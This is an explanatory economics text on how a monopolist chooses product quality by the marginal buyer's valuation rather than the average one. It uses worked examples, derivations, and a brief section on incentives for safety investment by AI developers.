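# Marginal versus average buyer valuation in a monopolist's quality choice

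## The buyer who decides and the buyers who do not

A monopolist, the only seller of a product, chooses both the product's quality and its price. Economists have known since the 1970s that its choice of quality depends on the buyer who is closest to not buying. When the product improves, the seller can raise the price only by what this buyer will pay for the improvement, but the gain to society depends on what all the buyers together would pay for it. Quality can therefore end up too low or too high, as an example with a market of five people shows.

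Suppose the only shop in a remote town sells electric heaters, and five people want one each. A plain heater costs the shop $20. For $30, it could stock a safer model with a switch that cuts the power if the heater tips over. Ruth has a cold house and small children, so the heater and the switch are both worth a lot to her. Greta lives alone in a well-insulated flat and could manage with a blanket. Omar, Ines and Paul fall in between. The table gives the most each would pay.

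| Buyer | Plain heater | Extra for the switch | Safer heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| Omar | $95 | $16 | $111 |
| Ines | $90 | $12 | $102 |
| Paul | $85 | $8 | $93 |
| Greta | $80 | $4 | $84 |

The shop posts one price for everybody. With plain heaters, its best price is $80. All five people buy (assuming a person buys when the price equals their limit), and the shop makes $60 on each heater, $300 in total. At $85 it would lose Greta and make only $260 from the other four, and at higher prices it would make even less.

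If the shop sells the safer model instead, the most it can charge without losing anyone is $84, Greta's limit. Each buyer pays $4 more, but each heater costs the shop $10 more, so profit falls to $270. If the shop charged $93 and lost Greta, its profit would be $252. So it stays with plain heaters, although the five switches would cost $50 and the five buyers value them at $60 in total.

Ruth would happily pay $20 for a switch that costs $10, but the shop has no way to collect the money from her without also asking Greta for it. Nor would it help if Ruth, Omar, Ines and Paul cared more. Double what those four would pay for the switch, and the price that keeps all five buyers is still $84. (The shop would then do slightly better by dropping Greta and charging the others $101, but the resulting $284 is still less than it makes on plain heaters.)

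### The terms

The figures in the table are each person's willingness to pay, the highest price at which that person would buy. Ranked from highest to lowest, they give the inverse demand P(x, q), the highest price at which the seller can sell x units of quality q. Here P(5, plain) is $80, P(4, plain) is $85 and P(5, safer) is $84. Quality means any feature that raises willingness to pay and costs the seller something to provide. In one of the two papers that founded this literature, the economist Eytan Sheshinski gave the examples of reliability, durability and, for transport, the frequency, speed and safety of travel.

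Greta is the marginal buyer, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying at the current price. The other four are inframarginal buyers, who would still buy at a higher price. The marginal buyer's valuation of one more unit of quality, P_q(x, q), equals the amount by which the price can rise while sales stay the same. If the switch counts as one unit of quality, this valuation is $4, while the average across all buyers is $12. The shop compares $4 with the $10 cost of a switch, but the right comparison for society is between $12 and $10.

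Surplus is the gain from trade. A buyer's surplus is willingness to pay minus the price, so at $80 Ruth gains $20 on a plain heater and Greta gains nothing. The five buyers together gain $50, and the shop's $300 profit brings the total to $350. Safer heaters at $84 would give the buyers $90 and the shop $270, for a total of $360. The social optimum is the quantity and quality that maximize this total, whoever receives it. The price cancels out of the total because it only moves money from buyers to the shop. Surplus is a blunt measure because it counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's, and people with little money cannot offer much even for things they badly need.

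The shop also chooses how many people to sell to. Suppose a sixth neighbour, Viktor, would pay $50 for a plain heater. To sell him one, the shop would have to charge everybody $50, and its profit would fall to $180. Viktor therefore goes without, even though a heater costs the shop only $20. People like him, who value the product above its cost but do not buy at the monopoly price, are called excluded buyers, and their exclusion is the usual objection to monopoly. The shop also has no reason to consider Viktor's opinion of the switch, unless he likes it so much that he would pay close to the going price. The marginal buyer is the person who values the product least among those who buy it, and other people in town may value it much less.

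### Least committed is not the same as least concerned

Greta is the marginal buyer because she has the least to gain from the purchase as a whole, but she need not care least about the switch. Suppose instead that Greta has the toddler and Ruth lives alone in her cold house. The middle column of the table is now reversed, so the switch is worth $20 to Greta, $16 to Paul, $12 to Ines, $8 to Omar and $4 to Ruth. Suppose also that the switch now costs $14.

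Greta would pay $100 for the safer heater, and the other four would pay between $101 and $104, so the shop can sell to all five at $100. It makes $66 on each heater, or $330 in total. That is $30 more than before, so it fits the switches. But the five switches now cost $70 and are worth only $60 to the buyers, so quality is too high. Total surplus drops from $350 to $340, and the buyers' share drops from $50 to $10. Ruth pays $20 extra for a switch worth $4 to her, but she still buys because she would rather have the heater at that price than no heater.

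The shop makes the right choice in the case between these two, where every buyer values the switch equally. If the switch is worth $12 to each of them, the price can rise by exactly $12, so the shop fits switches whenever they cost less than that, which is also when society gains from them. Glenn Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Monopoly* (2022), state more generally that a monopolist chooses the optimal quality when all buyers are alike.

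The difference in taste for quality between committed and hesitant buyers therefore matters, and it varies by feature. For many features, the keenest users probably also value improvements the most. Weyl and White (2014), in *Let the Right "One" Win*, give the example of a video game console. The maker can profit from the value that extra games have for people who are undecided about buying a console, but not from the much larger value those games have for hard-core gamers who will buy one regardless. A beginner's tutorial in software, by contrast, is likely to be worth more to hesitant newcomers, who need it, than to devoted users, who skip it.

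### Where the result comes from

Michael Spence published the argument in 1975 in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, and Sheshinski followed in 1976 with *Price, Quality and Quantity Regulation in Monopoly Situations*. The result is that a monopolist sets quality by what the marginal buyer would pay for a little more of it, whereas the social optimum depends on what buyers would pay on average. For a given number of buyers, quality is too low if the average valuation is higher than the marginal buyer's and too high if it is lower. Weyl and White call the resulting gap the Spence distortion.

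The "marginal buyer" can be a unit of purchase rather than a separate person. To justify adding up surplus, Sheshinski assumed that all consumers are identical and that each chooses how much to buy. The last unit each consumer buys then sets the price, and the earlier units correspond to Ruth and Omar.

Monopoly has a more predictable effect on price than on quality. At any given quality, a monopolist that charges everyone the same price charges too much. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018), in *Quality overprovision in cable television markets*, start from Spence's case of one seller and one product and stress that theory alone does not settle whether quality will be too high or too low. That depends on the buyers, so it has to be measured.

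The value of quality to inframarginal buyers is hard to measure because prices carry no information about it. Spence put this fact at the centre of his paper and traced the market failure to it. If the heater shop tries the safer model at different prices, it will find that everyone still buys at $84 and that Greta leaves at $85, so it can work out that the switch is worth about $4 to her. Its sales records contain nothing about the $20 that the switch is worth to Ruth. To discover that, the shop would have to raise the price of each model until even Ruth stopped buying, which no shop would do on purpose. A regulator who wanted to order the right quality would have the same difficulty, because it needs the average value over all buyers. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, makes a similar complaint about the theory's own test, which requires knowing how the value of extra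 quality changes along the whole demand curve. Nobody observes this in practice for inframarginal buyers.

### What the result assumes

The argument requires one seller, one price, one version of the product, and quality that buyers can see. The heater shop example relies on all four conditions.

With only one seller, Greta's alternative to buying is going without. Gaudin (2022), in *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, cautions that pure monopolies seldom exist. A rival shop would bring in a second kind of marginal buyer, someone who will buy a heater but could buy it from either shop. Competition makes sellers give more weight to buyers who might switch. Weyl and White explain that whether this brings quality closer to the average valuation depends on whether those buyers resemble the average buyer more than people who might not buy at all do. They think gamers choosing between an Xbox and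 a PlayStation probably do. They suggest the reverse for Apple in the 1990s, when artists and designers deciding whether to give up pencil and paper may have had more in common with the typical Mac user than people choosing between a Mac and a Windows machine did.

The distortion depends just as much on the shop charging everyone the same price. If the shop knew each buyer's limit and could charge it, then in the first version of the story it would collect $510 for safer heaters that cost it $150, and $450 for plain ones that cost $100. It would earn $10 more by stocking the safer model, which equals society's gain from the switches. This would remove the distortion but leave the buyers with no surplus. Stocking both models would achieve part of this, because the shop could keep the plain heater at $80 and sell the safer one to Ruth and Omar at $96.

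Sibly describes Spence and Sheshinski's model as one of full information, which means buyers can see quality. If nobody could tell a heater with a working switch from one without, even Ruth would have no reason to pay extra for a claim she could not check, and the shop would have no reason to spend the $10.

A further assumption is that whatever buyers value about quality shows up in what they will pay for the product. Sibly doubts this, using the example of pressure in a town's water supply. A household may value high pressure because it would help to put out a fire, but this benefit does not depend on how much water the household uses, so it does not affect its demand for water. When buyers value quality in this way, and under fairly ordinary assumptions about cost, he finds that the monopolist's quality falls short of the efficient level. The result also leaves out anyone who is neither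 buyer nor seller, such as a neighbour harmed when a heater starts a fire.

### Why the question arises for AI

Much of the worry about safety at artificial intelligence (AI) companies concerns competition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a firm that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon agreed. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents and their profits, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts.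 Companies might race less if they had fewer rivals, and a single dominant developer would have the least reason to hurry, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to other firms and finds that it may spend too little on safety because it is not paid for all of the surplus that safety creates. The heater shop had the same problem with Ruth. A dominant developer's customers might include a hospital that could hardly work without its model and a subscriber who is about to cancel. Would the developer's profits pay for safety, and which of those two customers would determine how much it spent?

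## The result derived, with quality too low, right and too high

A little calculus turns the heater shop's choice into a general rule. It also shows how far the chosen quality is from the best level, and how the answer changes when society can choose the number of buyers as well as the quality.

### The two conditions

Let C(x, q) be the total cost of supplying x units of quality q. A subscript denotes a rate of change, so C_q is what one more unit of quality adds to total cost when output stays the same, and C_x is the cost of one more unit of output. The monopolist sells x units at the price P(x, q), and its profit is

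x·P(x, q) − C(x, q).

Suppose it improves the product slightly and raises the price by just enough to keep sales at x. The price can rise by the marginal buyer's valuation, P_q(x, q), and the monopolist collects that increase on all x units. Revenue therefore goes up by x·P_q and cost goes up by C_q. Further improvement pays as long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost, so the monopolist stops where

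x·P_q(x, q) = C_q(x, q).

It chooses output by the usual rule for a monopoly. One more sale brings in the price P, but the monopolist has to lower the price to everyone else to make it, so it stops where P + x·P_x = C_x. (P_x is negative, because the price falls as sales rise.)

Now imagine a planner who aims for the social optimum. The planner counts each buyer's full willingness to pay, from the keenest buyer down to the x-th. With many buyers this sum is the area under the inverse demand curve, and total surplus is

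∫₀ˣ P(v, q) dv − C(x, q),

where v runs through the buyers in order. A little more quality adds P_q(v, q) to the willingness to pay of buyer v, so the planner stops improving the product where

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv = C_q(x, q).

The planner's rule for output is P = C_x, which means selling more until the price has fallen to the cost of another unit.

Dividing both quality conditions by x shows that the monopolist sets the cost of quality per buyer equal to the marginal buyer's valuation, while the planner sets it equal to the average valuation. In the heater shop, the switches cost $50, which was more than the monopolist's x·P_q of $20 (five times $4) but less than the planner's sum of $60.

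If better quality adds the same amount to the cost of every unit, as the switch did, then C_q is proportional to the number of buyers, x. The x cancels from the monopolist's condition, which becomes P_q = c′(q), where c(q) is the cost of one unit. Ellison presents it in this form, as do Crawford and colleagues.

When quality rises and the price follows the marginal buyer's valuation, each buyer gains their own valuation of the improvement and loses the price increase, which leaves the marginal buyer indifferent. Summed over all buyers, the net gain is ∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv − x·P_q(x, q), which is the difference between the planner's condition and the monopolist's. At the monopolist's chosen quality, a tiny change in quality leaves its profit unchanged, so any gain to the buyers is a gain to society. Quality is therefore too low if buyers as a group would be better off with a slightly better product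 at a correspondingly higher price, and too high if they would be better off with a slightly worse and cheaper one.

Two people can have the same limit price but value extra quality differently, so there may be no single marginal buyer. *201 Notes*, a set of course notes on product design and pricing, therefore averages this valuation over everyone who is indifferent about buying and compares that average with the average over all buyers. The conditions above do not change, because P_q(x, q) is then the average valuation among the indifferent people.

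### Steeper and flatter demand

Whether the average valuation of quality is above or below the marginal buyer's depends on the cross-derivative P_xq, which measures how the valuation changes along the demand curve from the keenest buyer to the least keen. If P_xq is negative all the way along, each successive buyer values quality less than the one before. The marginal buyer then values it least, so the average valuation is higher than the marginal one and quality is too low for that number of buyers. If P_xq is positive all the way along, the marginal buyer values quality most and quality is too high. If it is zero all the way along, all buyers value quality equally and the monopolist chooses the right quality.

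An improvement with a negative cross-derivative raises the demand curve more for buyers who value the good highly than for those who value it less, so the curve becomes steeper. A positive cross-derivative makes the curve flatter, and an improvement that everyone values equally shifts the whole curve up without changing its slope. The monopolist's price depends only on how far the curve rises at x.

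Integration by parts turns this into an exact formula:

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv − x·P_q(x, q) = −∫₀ˣ v·P_xq(v, q) dv.

The factor v on the right gives more weight to changes in taste near the margin. A drop in valuation between the ninetieth buyer and the ninety-first separates ninety people from the marginal buyer, while a drop between the second and the third separates only two. The formula also covers demand curves along which the cross-derivative changes sign, but the weighted sum, rather than the sign at any one point, then determines whether quality is too low, right or too high. Sibly thinks many realistic demand curves are like this, which makes the test even harder to apply to real data, as economists have tried to do for cable television.

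### One concert hall and three improvements

Suppose a concert hall is the only one in its area, charges everyone the same price, and has enough seats that one more listener costs it nothing. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much each person likes concerts. Tastes are spread evenly, so a tenth of the population has θ below 0.1, for example. The population has size 1, so the number of people who buy a ticket, x, is also their share of the population.

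A person of type θ would pay 1 + θ for a plain concert. The hall can also add an improvement. Quality q costs the hall q²/2, paid once, and is worth t(θ)·q to a person of type θ. There are three candidate improvements.

- Better acoustics are worth most to devoted listeners and nothing to people who barely notice the sound, so t = θ/2.
- Better heating is worth the same to everyone who sits in the hall, so t = 1/4.
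- An introductory talk is worth most to newcomers and nothing to people who already know the music, so t = (1 − θ)/2.

The talk is a variation on an example from Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988), in which a concert hall hands out booklets that explain the music and introduce the conductor. Wealthy regulars may already own books about music, so the booklets could matter more to people who are undecided about coming. Tirole also gives an extreme version of the heating case, a service such as free delivery that is worth the same sum to every buyer. This affects buyers in the same way as a price cut and gives the monopolist no reason to distort quality.

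Because the average θ is 1/2, the average valuation is 1/4 for all three improvements. The planner would admit everyone, since a seat costs nothing and everybody values it. Total surplus would then be 1.5 + q/4 − q²/2, which is highest at q = 0.25, where it equals 1.53125. The planner would therefore choose this quality for any of the three improvements.

The hall also admits everyone in all three cases. With a plain concert, a price p between 1 and 2 attracts a share 2 − p of the population, and the revenue p(2 − p) is highest at p = 1, the most that the least keen person will pay. That person, with θ = 0, is the marginal buyer. Better acoustics are worth nothing to them, so the hall cannot charge more for an improvement and keep the full audience, and it picks q = 0. Improving the sound, raising the price and letting the least keen stay at home would add at most q²/16 in revenue, against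 a cost of q²/2. Heating is worth q/4 to the marginal buyer, so the hall can raise the price by that much. The resulting gain in profit, q/4 − q²/2, is highest at q = 0.25. The talk is worth q/2 to the marginal buyer, so the hall maximises q/2 − q²/2 and picks q = 0.5.

| Improvement | Average valuation | Marginal buyer's valuation | Quality chosen | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
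|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heating | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0625 | 1.03125 | 0.5 | 1.53125 |
| Talk | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The cross-derivatives agree with the table: P_xq is −1/2 for acoustics, 0 for heating and +1/2 for the talk.

Society loses 0.03125 in both the acoustics case and the talk case, because 0 and 0.5 are equally far from the best quality and total surplus falls symmetrically on either side. The talk costs the hall 0.125 and is worth 0.125 to the audience as a whole, so it produces no net gain. With the acoustics, buyers miss an improvement they would have liked but keep the surplus of 0.5 they would have had from a plain concert. With the talk, their surplus falls by a quarter, and the most devoted listener pays 0.25 more for an explanation of music they already know by heart. The hall's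 profit is higher with the talk than in either of the other cases.

### The same buyers, or more of them

Since the hall sold to everyone, there was only one best quality to compare its quality with. Most monopolists set a price that keeps some people out, which creates two benchmarks. The same-quantity benchmark is the best quality for society if the number of buyers stays where the monopolist set it. The full-optimum benchmark is the best quality when society also chooses the number of buyers. Tirole warns that comparing average and marginal valuations shows only whether the monopolist's quality is too low, right or too high relative to the same-quantity benchmark.

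A monopolist makes headphones of quality q at a cost of q²/2 per pair. People's tastes θ are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a person with taste θ would pay up to θ(1 + q) for a pair. If the firm sells to the share x of people with the highest θ, its marginal buyer has θ = 1 − x, so P(x, q) = (1 − x)(1 + q).

The marginal buyer values a unit of quality at 1 − x, and a unit of quality adds q to the cost of a pair, so the monopolist sets q = 1 − x. It chooses output so that (1 − 2x)(1 + q) = q²/2. Together, these conditions give 3q² + 2q − 2 = 0, so q ≈ 0.55 and x ≈ 0.45. The firm sells to 45% of people at a price of 0.85.

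The average buyer values quality more than the marginal buyer does. Buyers with θ between 0.55 and 1 have an average valuation of 0.77, so 0.77 is the best quality for them. By the same-quantity benchmark, the quality of the monopolist's headphones is too low.

A planner who could also choose the number of buyers would lower the price to cost and sell to many more people. The average valuation among the keenest share x is 1 − x/2, so the planner sets q = 1 − x/2 and sells until (1 − x)(1 + q) = q²/2. Together these conditions give the same equation as the monopolist's, 3q² + 2q − 2 = 0. The planner therefore chooses the same quality as the monopolist, 0.55, and sells to 90% of people.

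| | Quality | Share who buy | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.473 |
| Best quality for the same buyers | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| Full optimum | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.631 |

Improving the headphones for existing buyers would add about 0.01 to total surplus, while selling the current headphones to everyone who values them above cost would add about 0.16. Nearly all the harm in this market therefore comes from the price. The quality is already right by the full-optimum benchmark.

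The monopolist and the planner choose exactly the same quality because tastes are evenly spread. This makes the inverse demand curve a straight line, so at any given quality the planner sells exactly twice as much as the monopolist. The monopolist's marginal buyer, at θ = 0.55, is therefore in the middle of the planner's buyers, who run from about 0.10 to 1. The middle buyer in an evenly spread group has the group's average taste, so the monopolist and the planner base quality on the same valuation. Lambertini (1998), in *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*, finds the same pattern in a closely related model, where the monopolist offers the planner's quality to half as many people, and Tirole sets it as an exercise.

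The match also requires that both the monopolist and the planner leave some people unserved. Tastes were evenly spread in the concert hall too, but the hall had already sold to everyone, so the planner had nobody left to add and the average valuation of acoustics stayed above the marginal one. Lambertini finds that a monopolist selling to the whole market undersupplies quality in his model. With full coverage the two benchmarks coincide, so nothing offsets the shortfall.

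A different spread of tastes can push quality above the full optimum even when the keenest buyers care most about quality. Suppose the headphone maker faces ten people with θ = 1 and ten with θ = 0.3. It sells only to the first ten, at q = 1 and a price of 2, and earns 15. To sell to all twenty, it would have to cut its price so far that it could earn at most 6.9. Its ten buyers are identical, so its quality is exactly right by the same-quantity benchmark. The planner would sell to all twenty. Their average taste is 0.65, so the best quality is 0.65, and total surplus rises from 15 to about 17.2. The monopolist's quality is too high because its price excludes the ten people who would have preferred a cheaper, plainer product.

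Ellison describes two forces. The monopolist attends to the marginal buyer instead of the average one, and it serves fewer people. When keen buyers value quality most, the first force lowers quality and the second raises it, because the few people who buy are the ones who care about quality. The net effect depends on how much the monopolist restricts its sales. Lambertini attributes to Spence the conclusion that quality is too low when the monopolist's output is close to optimal and too high when its output is small.

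Lambertini also sets out a neater test from Spence's paper. It uses the monopolist's maximum profit at each quality as a share of the maximum total surplus achievable at that quality. The monopolist's quality will be below the full optimum if this share falls as quality rises, and above it if the share rises. With evenly spread tastes, the headphone maker always captures half the achievable surplus, so the quality that maximises its profit also maximises total surplus. With the two groups of ten, it captures about 84% at a quality of 0.65 and 94% at a quality of 1, because the people it sells to account for more of the value when quality is higher.

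As Tirole argues, the choice of benchmark depends on the proposed policy. Someone deciding whether to replace a monopoly with an organisation run in the public interest should compare the monopoly with the full optimum and count all the losses together. Someone who would keep the monopoly and only raise its quality, with a subsidy or a minimum standard, should use the same-quantity benchmark, provided the policy does not lead the monopolist to cut its sales.

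That proviso matters. Suppose a regulator orders the headphone maker to raise quality to 0.77 but leaves it free to set the price. The firm charges 1.04, its sales drop to 42% of the population, and total surplus falls from 0.473 to 0.460. In this market, no quality standard can raise total surplus on its own. Monopoly pricing yields three quarters of the maximum surplus possible at any given quality, so the best quality under monopoly pricing is also the best quality overall, and the firm has already chosen it.

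The concert hall is more surprising because its acoustics were too poor by both benchmarks. If a regulator orders the hall to provide the optimal quality of 0.25, the hall raises the price from 1 to 1.0625, and about 5.6% of people stop coming. The higher price adds very little revenue, but the concerts these people miss were worth about 0.057 to them in total, more than the 0.031 that the better sound would have added. Total surplus falls to 1.474. The order would raise total surplus only if the regulator also held the price at 1.

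### Sheshinski's consumers

Each consumer in these examples buys one unit or none, whereas Sheshinski's consumers are identical and each chooses how much to buy. He aimed to find the optimal combination of quality and quantity, compare it with a monopoly's choice, and examine how various regulations would change that choice.

Each of his consumers has the utility function u(x, q) + y, where x is the amount of the product consumed, q is its quality and y is spending on everything else. Each consumer buys until the value of the last unit, u_x(x, q), equals the price, so u_x(x, q) gives the inverse demand curve. Because utility is linear in y and all consumers are the same, the area under this curve correctly measures benefit.

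The two quality conditions also apply here, with units in place of people. The monopolist responds to what quality adds to the value of the last unit, while the planner responds to what it adds to the value of all units together. This is why identical consumers do not remove the distortion here, although they do in models where each person buys one unit.

Light bulbs are a useful example, which Tirole's textbook treats at length. Suppose a household cares only about total hours of light, so that two bulbs lasting a year each are as good as one lasting two years. If it already has h thousand hours, it would pay 10 − h dollars for another thousand. A bulb that lasts q thousand hours costs 1 + q² dollars to make. Bulbs that last one thousand hours then produce light at the lowest cost, $2 per thousand hours.

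The monopolist makes those same bulbs, but it sells four to each household at $6 apiece, whereas the planner would supply eight at $2. Yet the cross-derivative is negative. At the monopolist's choice, one more unit of durability adds $6 to the value of the average bulb and only $2 to the value of the last one, and the same-quantity benchmark is a bulb that lasts about 1,670 hours. The benchmark bulb lasts longer because, when a household can have only four bulbs, the only way to give it more light is to make each one last longer. A planner who can supply more bulbs doesn't need to do this. The underlying result, which Peter Swan published in 1970 and Tirole presents, is that a monopoly chooses the efficient durability if consumers care only about total service and the cost of making a bulb does not depend on how many the firm makes.

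*Examining Quality Distortion* (Sibly, 2006) avoids this difficulty with a measure that holds production cost fixed instead of quantity. Sibly calls quality skewed if the monopolist could give consumers more benefit from the same resources by shifting some from quantity to quality, or the other way round. The light bulbs are not skewed, since no other mix of number and durability would provide more light at the same cost. The measure separates the monopolist's underproduction from any wrong balance between quantity and quality. This clarifies the source of a distortion, but its direction remains ambiguous because selling too little can itself raise or lower the best quality, depending on costs and tastes.

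### Value that the demand curve misses

In his 2003 paper, Sibly raises a more basic objection, which his example of water pressure and house fires illustrates. The planner's condition treats the area under the demand curve as the whole benefit to consumers. In Sheshinski's notation, that area equals u(x, q) − u(0, q), the benefit of consuming x units rather than none. If a consumer gains from quality even when consuming nothing, u(0, q) also rises with q, and the area under the curve leaves this gain out. According to Sibly, Sheshinski noticed that there might be a constant term like u(0, q) but did not consider that it might depend on quality.

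Sibly calls this part of the benefit autonomous, because it does not vary with the amount consumed. Besides water pressure he mentions people who enjoy knowing that their cheese is a good one, over and above the pleasure of each mouthful. The monopolist cannot earn anything from a benefit that leaves demand unchanged, so it ignores it. The planner's condition should include it:

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv + u_q(0, q) = C_q(x, q).

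As long as people like quality, the added term is positive and the right quality is higher than the demand curve suggests. The objection therefore weakens the cross-derivative test only when the cross-derivative is positive. When it is negative, quality is too low for that number of buyers, and the benefit missing from the demand curve makes the shortfall larger. When it is positive, the test implies that quality is too high, which may be wrong. Suppose the concert hall put its introductory talk online for free, and every resident gained a further 0.25 for each unit of quality whether or not they bought a ticket. The best quality would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which is what the hall had chosen. If the online benefit were any larger, the hall's chosen quality would be too low.

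This objection has a good reply when people either buy a product once or do without it. When water is metered, protection against fire adds nothing to what a household would pay for another litre. But if the utility charged a flat connection fee and cut off anyone who refused to pay, the household would count that protection when deciding whether to pay the fee. The heater shop's customers face the same kind of choice. Ruth cannot have the safety switch without the heater, so her $120 already includes everything she values about the switch, including any peace of mind. When each buyer takes one unit or none, as in Tirole's derivation, P_q is the buyer's whole valuation of quality. The demand curve then misses only the benefits that people receive without buying, like the talk posted online, and those are better described as effects on outsiders than as errors in measuring demand.

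Sibly (2004) would not accept the reply as a general one. In *Ramsey Prices and Qualities*, he calls the assumption of one unit per buyer highly restrictive and argues that for most goods the amount people buy varies with quality. He adds that people often buy one unit because of practical obstacles more than tastes. For example, someone may need only a fifth of a car but have to buy a whole one or none. The reason does not matter for this argument, because anyone facing that choice will consider everything they value about the car. So the reply holds for products with an all-or-nothing price, but Sibly's objection stands for products priced by the amount used.

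Spence called his own results "somewhat discouraging". Sibly, who quotes the phrase, thinks we shouldn't be too pessimistic. A regulator does not need to know the cross-derivative at every point on the curve if it can find out whether buyers as a group would gain from slightly better quality at a correspondingly higher price. He suggests using a survey, which could also pick up the benefits that demand curves leave out.

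## Quality paid for once, sold in tiers or given away

The headphone maker paid for better quality with every pair it made. A software company writes a program once and can then copy it almost for free. An AI developer likewise pays to train a model once, however many people use it, although running the model for each of them also costs something. The concert hall's improvements had up-front costs too, but the hall sold to everyone. When a seller pays for quality up front and excludes some people, the shortfall in quality has two sources.

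### A cost paid once

Suppose a program of quality q is worth θq to a person of type θ. Tastes are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, development costs q²/2, and copies cost nothing to make. If the company sells to the share x of the population with the highest θ, the marginal buyer has θ = 1 − x and will pay (1 − x)q, so revenue is x(1 − x)q. Revenue is highest at x = 1/2 for any q, so the company sells to half the population. Its profit is then q/4 − q²/2, which is highest at q = 1/4.

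Its buyers have θ between 1/2 and 1, so their average valuation of quality is 3/4. They make up half the population, so a unit of quality is worth 3/8 to them in total, which is the best quality by the same-quantity benchmark. A planner would give the program to everybody, since copies cost nothing. A unit of quality is worth 1/2 to the whole population, so the full optimum is 1/2.

| | Quality | Share who have it | Total surplus |
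|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.063 |
| Best quality for the same buyers | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0.070 |
| Full optimum | 1/2 | 1 | 0.125 |

The monopolist provides half the quality it should. A unit of quality could be worth 1/2 to the population, but the monopolist collects only 1/4 as revenue. Its buyers keep 1/8, because they pay the marginal buyer's valuation and most of them value quality more. The remaining 1/8 is what the unit would be worth to the people it excludes, if they had the program. So the marginal-buyer rule accounts for half of the shortfall (from 3/8 down to 1/4) and the exclusion accounts for the other half (from 1/2 down to 3/8).

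Excluded buyers had the opposite effect in the headphone example. Better quality there made each unit more expensive to produce, so the planner compared the extra cost per unit with the average taste for quality, which less keen buyers lowered. When quality is paid for only once, the planner compares its cost with the total value buyers place on it, and every additional buyer adds to that total. This removes one reason for quality to be too high. The headphone maker that faced two groups of ten people made its product too good because it had excluded the ten who wanted something plainer. If it had paid for quality only once, including those ten would have justified even better headphones.

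A minimum standard also works better here than it did for the headphones or the concert hall. The company sells to half the population at any quality, so a regulator can demand more without driving buyers away. A standard of 3/8 raises total surplus from 0.063 to 0.070. If the regulator requires the full-optimum quality of 1/2, the company's profit falls to zero and total surplus falls back to 0.063, because half the population still has no program and the improvement beyond 3/8 costs more than it is worth to the other half.

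A larger market raises quality but doesn't close the gap. If the population doubles, revenue doubles at every quality while the development cost stays the same. The monopolist's quality and both benchmarks then double, so the monopolist still provides half of the full optimum.

### Versions made by switching features off

The company could also sell several versions. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study a monopolist that develops one product and makes cheaper versions by removing features. In their Microsoft Word example, a basic subscriber could receive the same code as a premium subscriber, with functions such as revision history switched off. Developing the whole range costs no more than developing the best version.

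In their model, a version of quality q is worth g(q) + θq to a person of type θ. The first term, g(q), is the same for everyone and grows more slowly as quality rises. It can stand for basic tasks that everyone needs, while θq stands for advanced tasks that matter much more to some people than to others.

The efficient policy is to give everyone the best version, because withholding features saves nothing. Its quality should satisfy

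g′(q) + E[θ] = c′(q),

where E[θ] is the average type and c(q) is the development cost. In other words, the marginal cost of quality should equal its average marginal value in the whole population. (The population has size 1, so the average and the total are the same number.)

The monopolist still has a reason to withhold features. It cannot tell which buyers are keen, so it has to let people choose a version. If the basic version were nearly as good as the full one, keen buyers would buy the basic one to save money. Making the basic version worse lets the company charge more for the full version.

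To see how much it spends on the full version, suppose it improves that version slightly. People on lower tiers keep the same features at the same prices, so any extra revenue has to come from the people who buy the full version. Their price can rise only by what the least keen of them would pay for the improvement. If that person has type b, and F(b) is the share of the population with a lower type, the company stops where

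(1 − F(b)) · (g′(q) + b) = c′(q).

This is the monopolist's earlier condition, x·P_q = C_q, applied to the top tier instead of the whole market. The buyer whose valuation of quality matters is now the lowest type who gets the undamaged product. This buyer is close to choosing a slightly worse version of the program, but may have no intention of giving it up.

Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that the monopolist's top quality is always below the efficient level. The company collects g′(q) only from people in the top tier, although everyone would gain it. b(1 − F(b)) is less than the average type because the people above b alone contribute at least that much to the average. An improvement therefore always earns the company less than it would be worth to the population.

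Most of the graphs use evenly spread tastes, g(q) = √q and a cost of q²/2. The efficient quality is then 1. The monopolist's best version has a quality of about 0.65, and 81% of people get it. The other 19% get versions that range from 0.25 to 0.65. Raising the top quality to 1 would not help these people, because the monopolist would still sell them the same damaged versions.

In the standard theory of tiers, which Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen published in 1978, each version has its own production cost. The keenest buyer gets the efficient quality and only the others get too little. When the cost is paid once, even the keenest buyer gets too little, because the price of the last improvement has to suit everybody in the top tier. If people well above the cutoff b came to care even more about quality, the efficient quality would rise but the monopolist's choice would normally stay the same,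 just as the heater shop's choice didn't depend on what Ruth would pay for the switch.

Tiers do not help in the simplest case, where value is just θq with no common part g(q). The monopolist does best by selling one version at one price, so the quality of 1/4 and the half share hold even if it can offer more versions. At the other extreme, when the common part matters a great deal or quality is very expensive, everyone gets the same version. The company damages its product for some buyers only between these extremes. A growing market makes the development cost smaller relative to revenue, which improves the top version but can move more people onto damaged ones.

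In this model, banning damaged versions lowers the top quality further. With tiers, the company can price each step up in quality separately and sell the last step only to people who will pay well for it. If it can sell only one version, it has to price the whole product low enough to keep the least keen buyer, so an improvement earns less.

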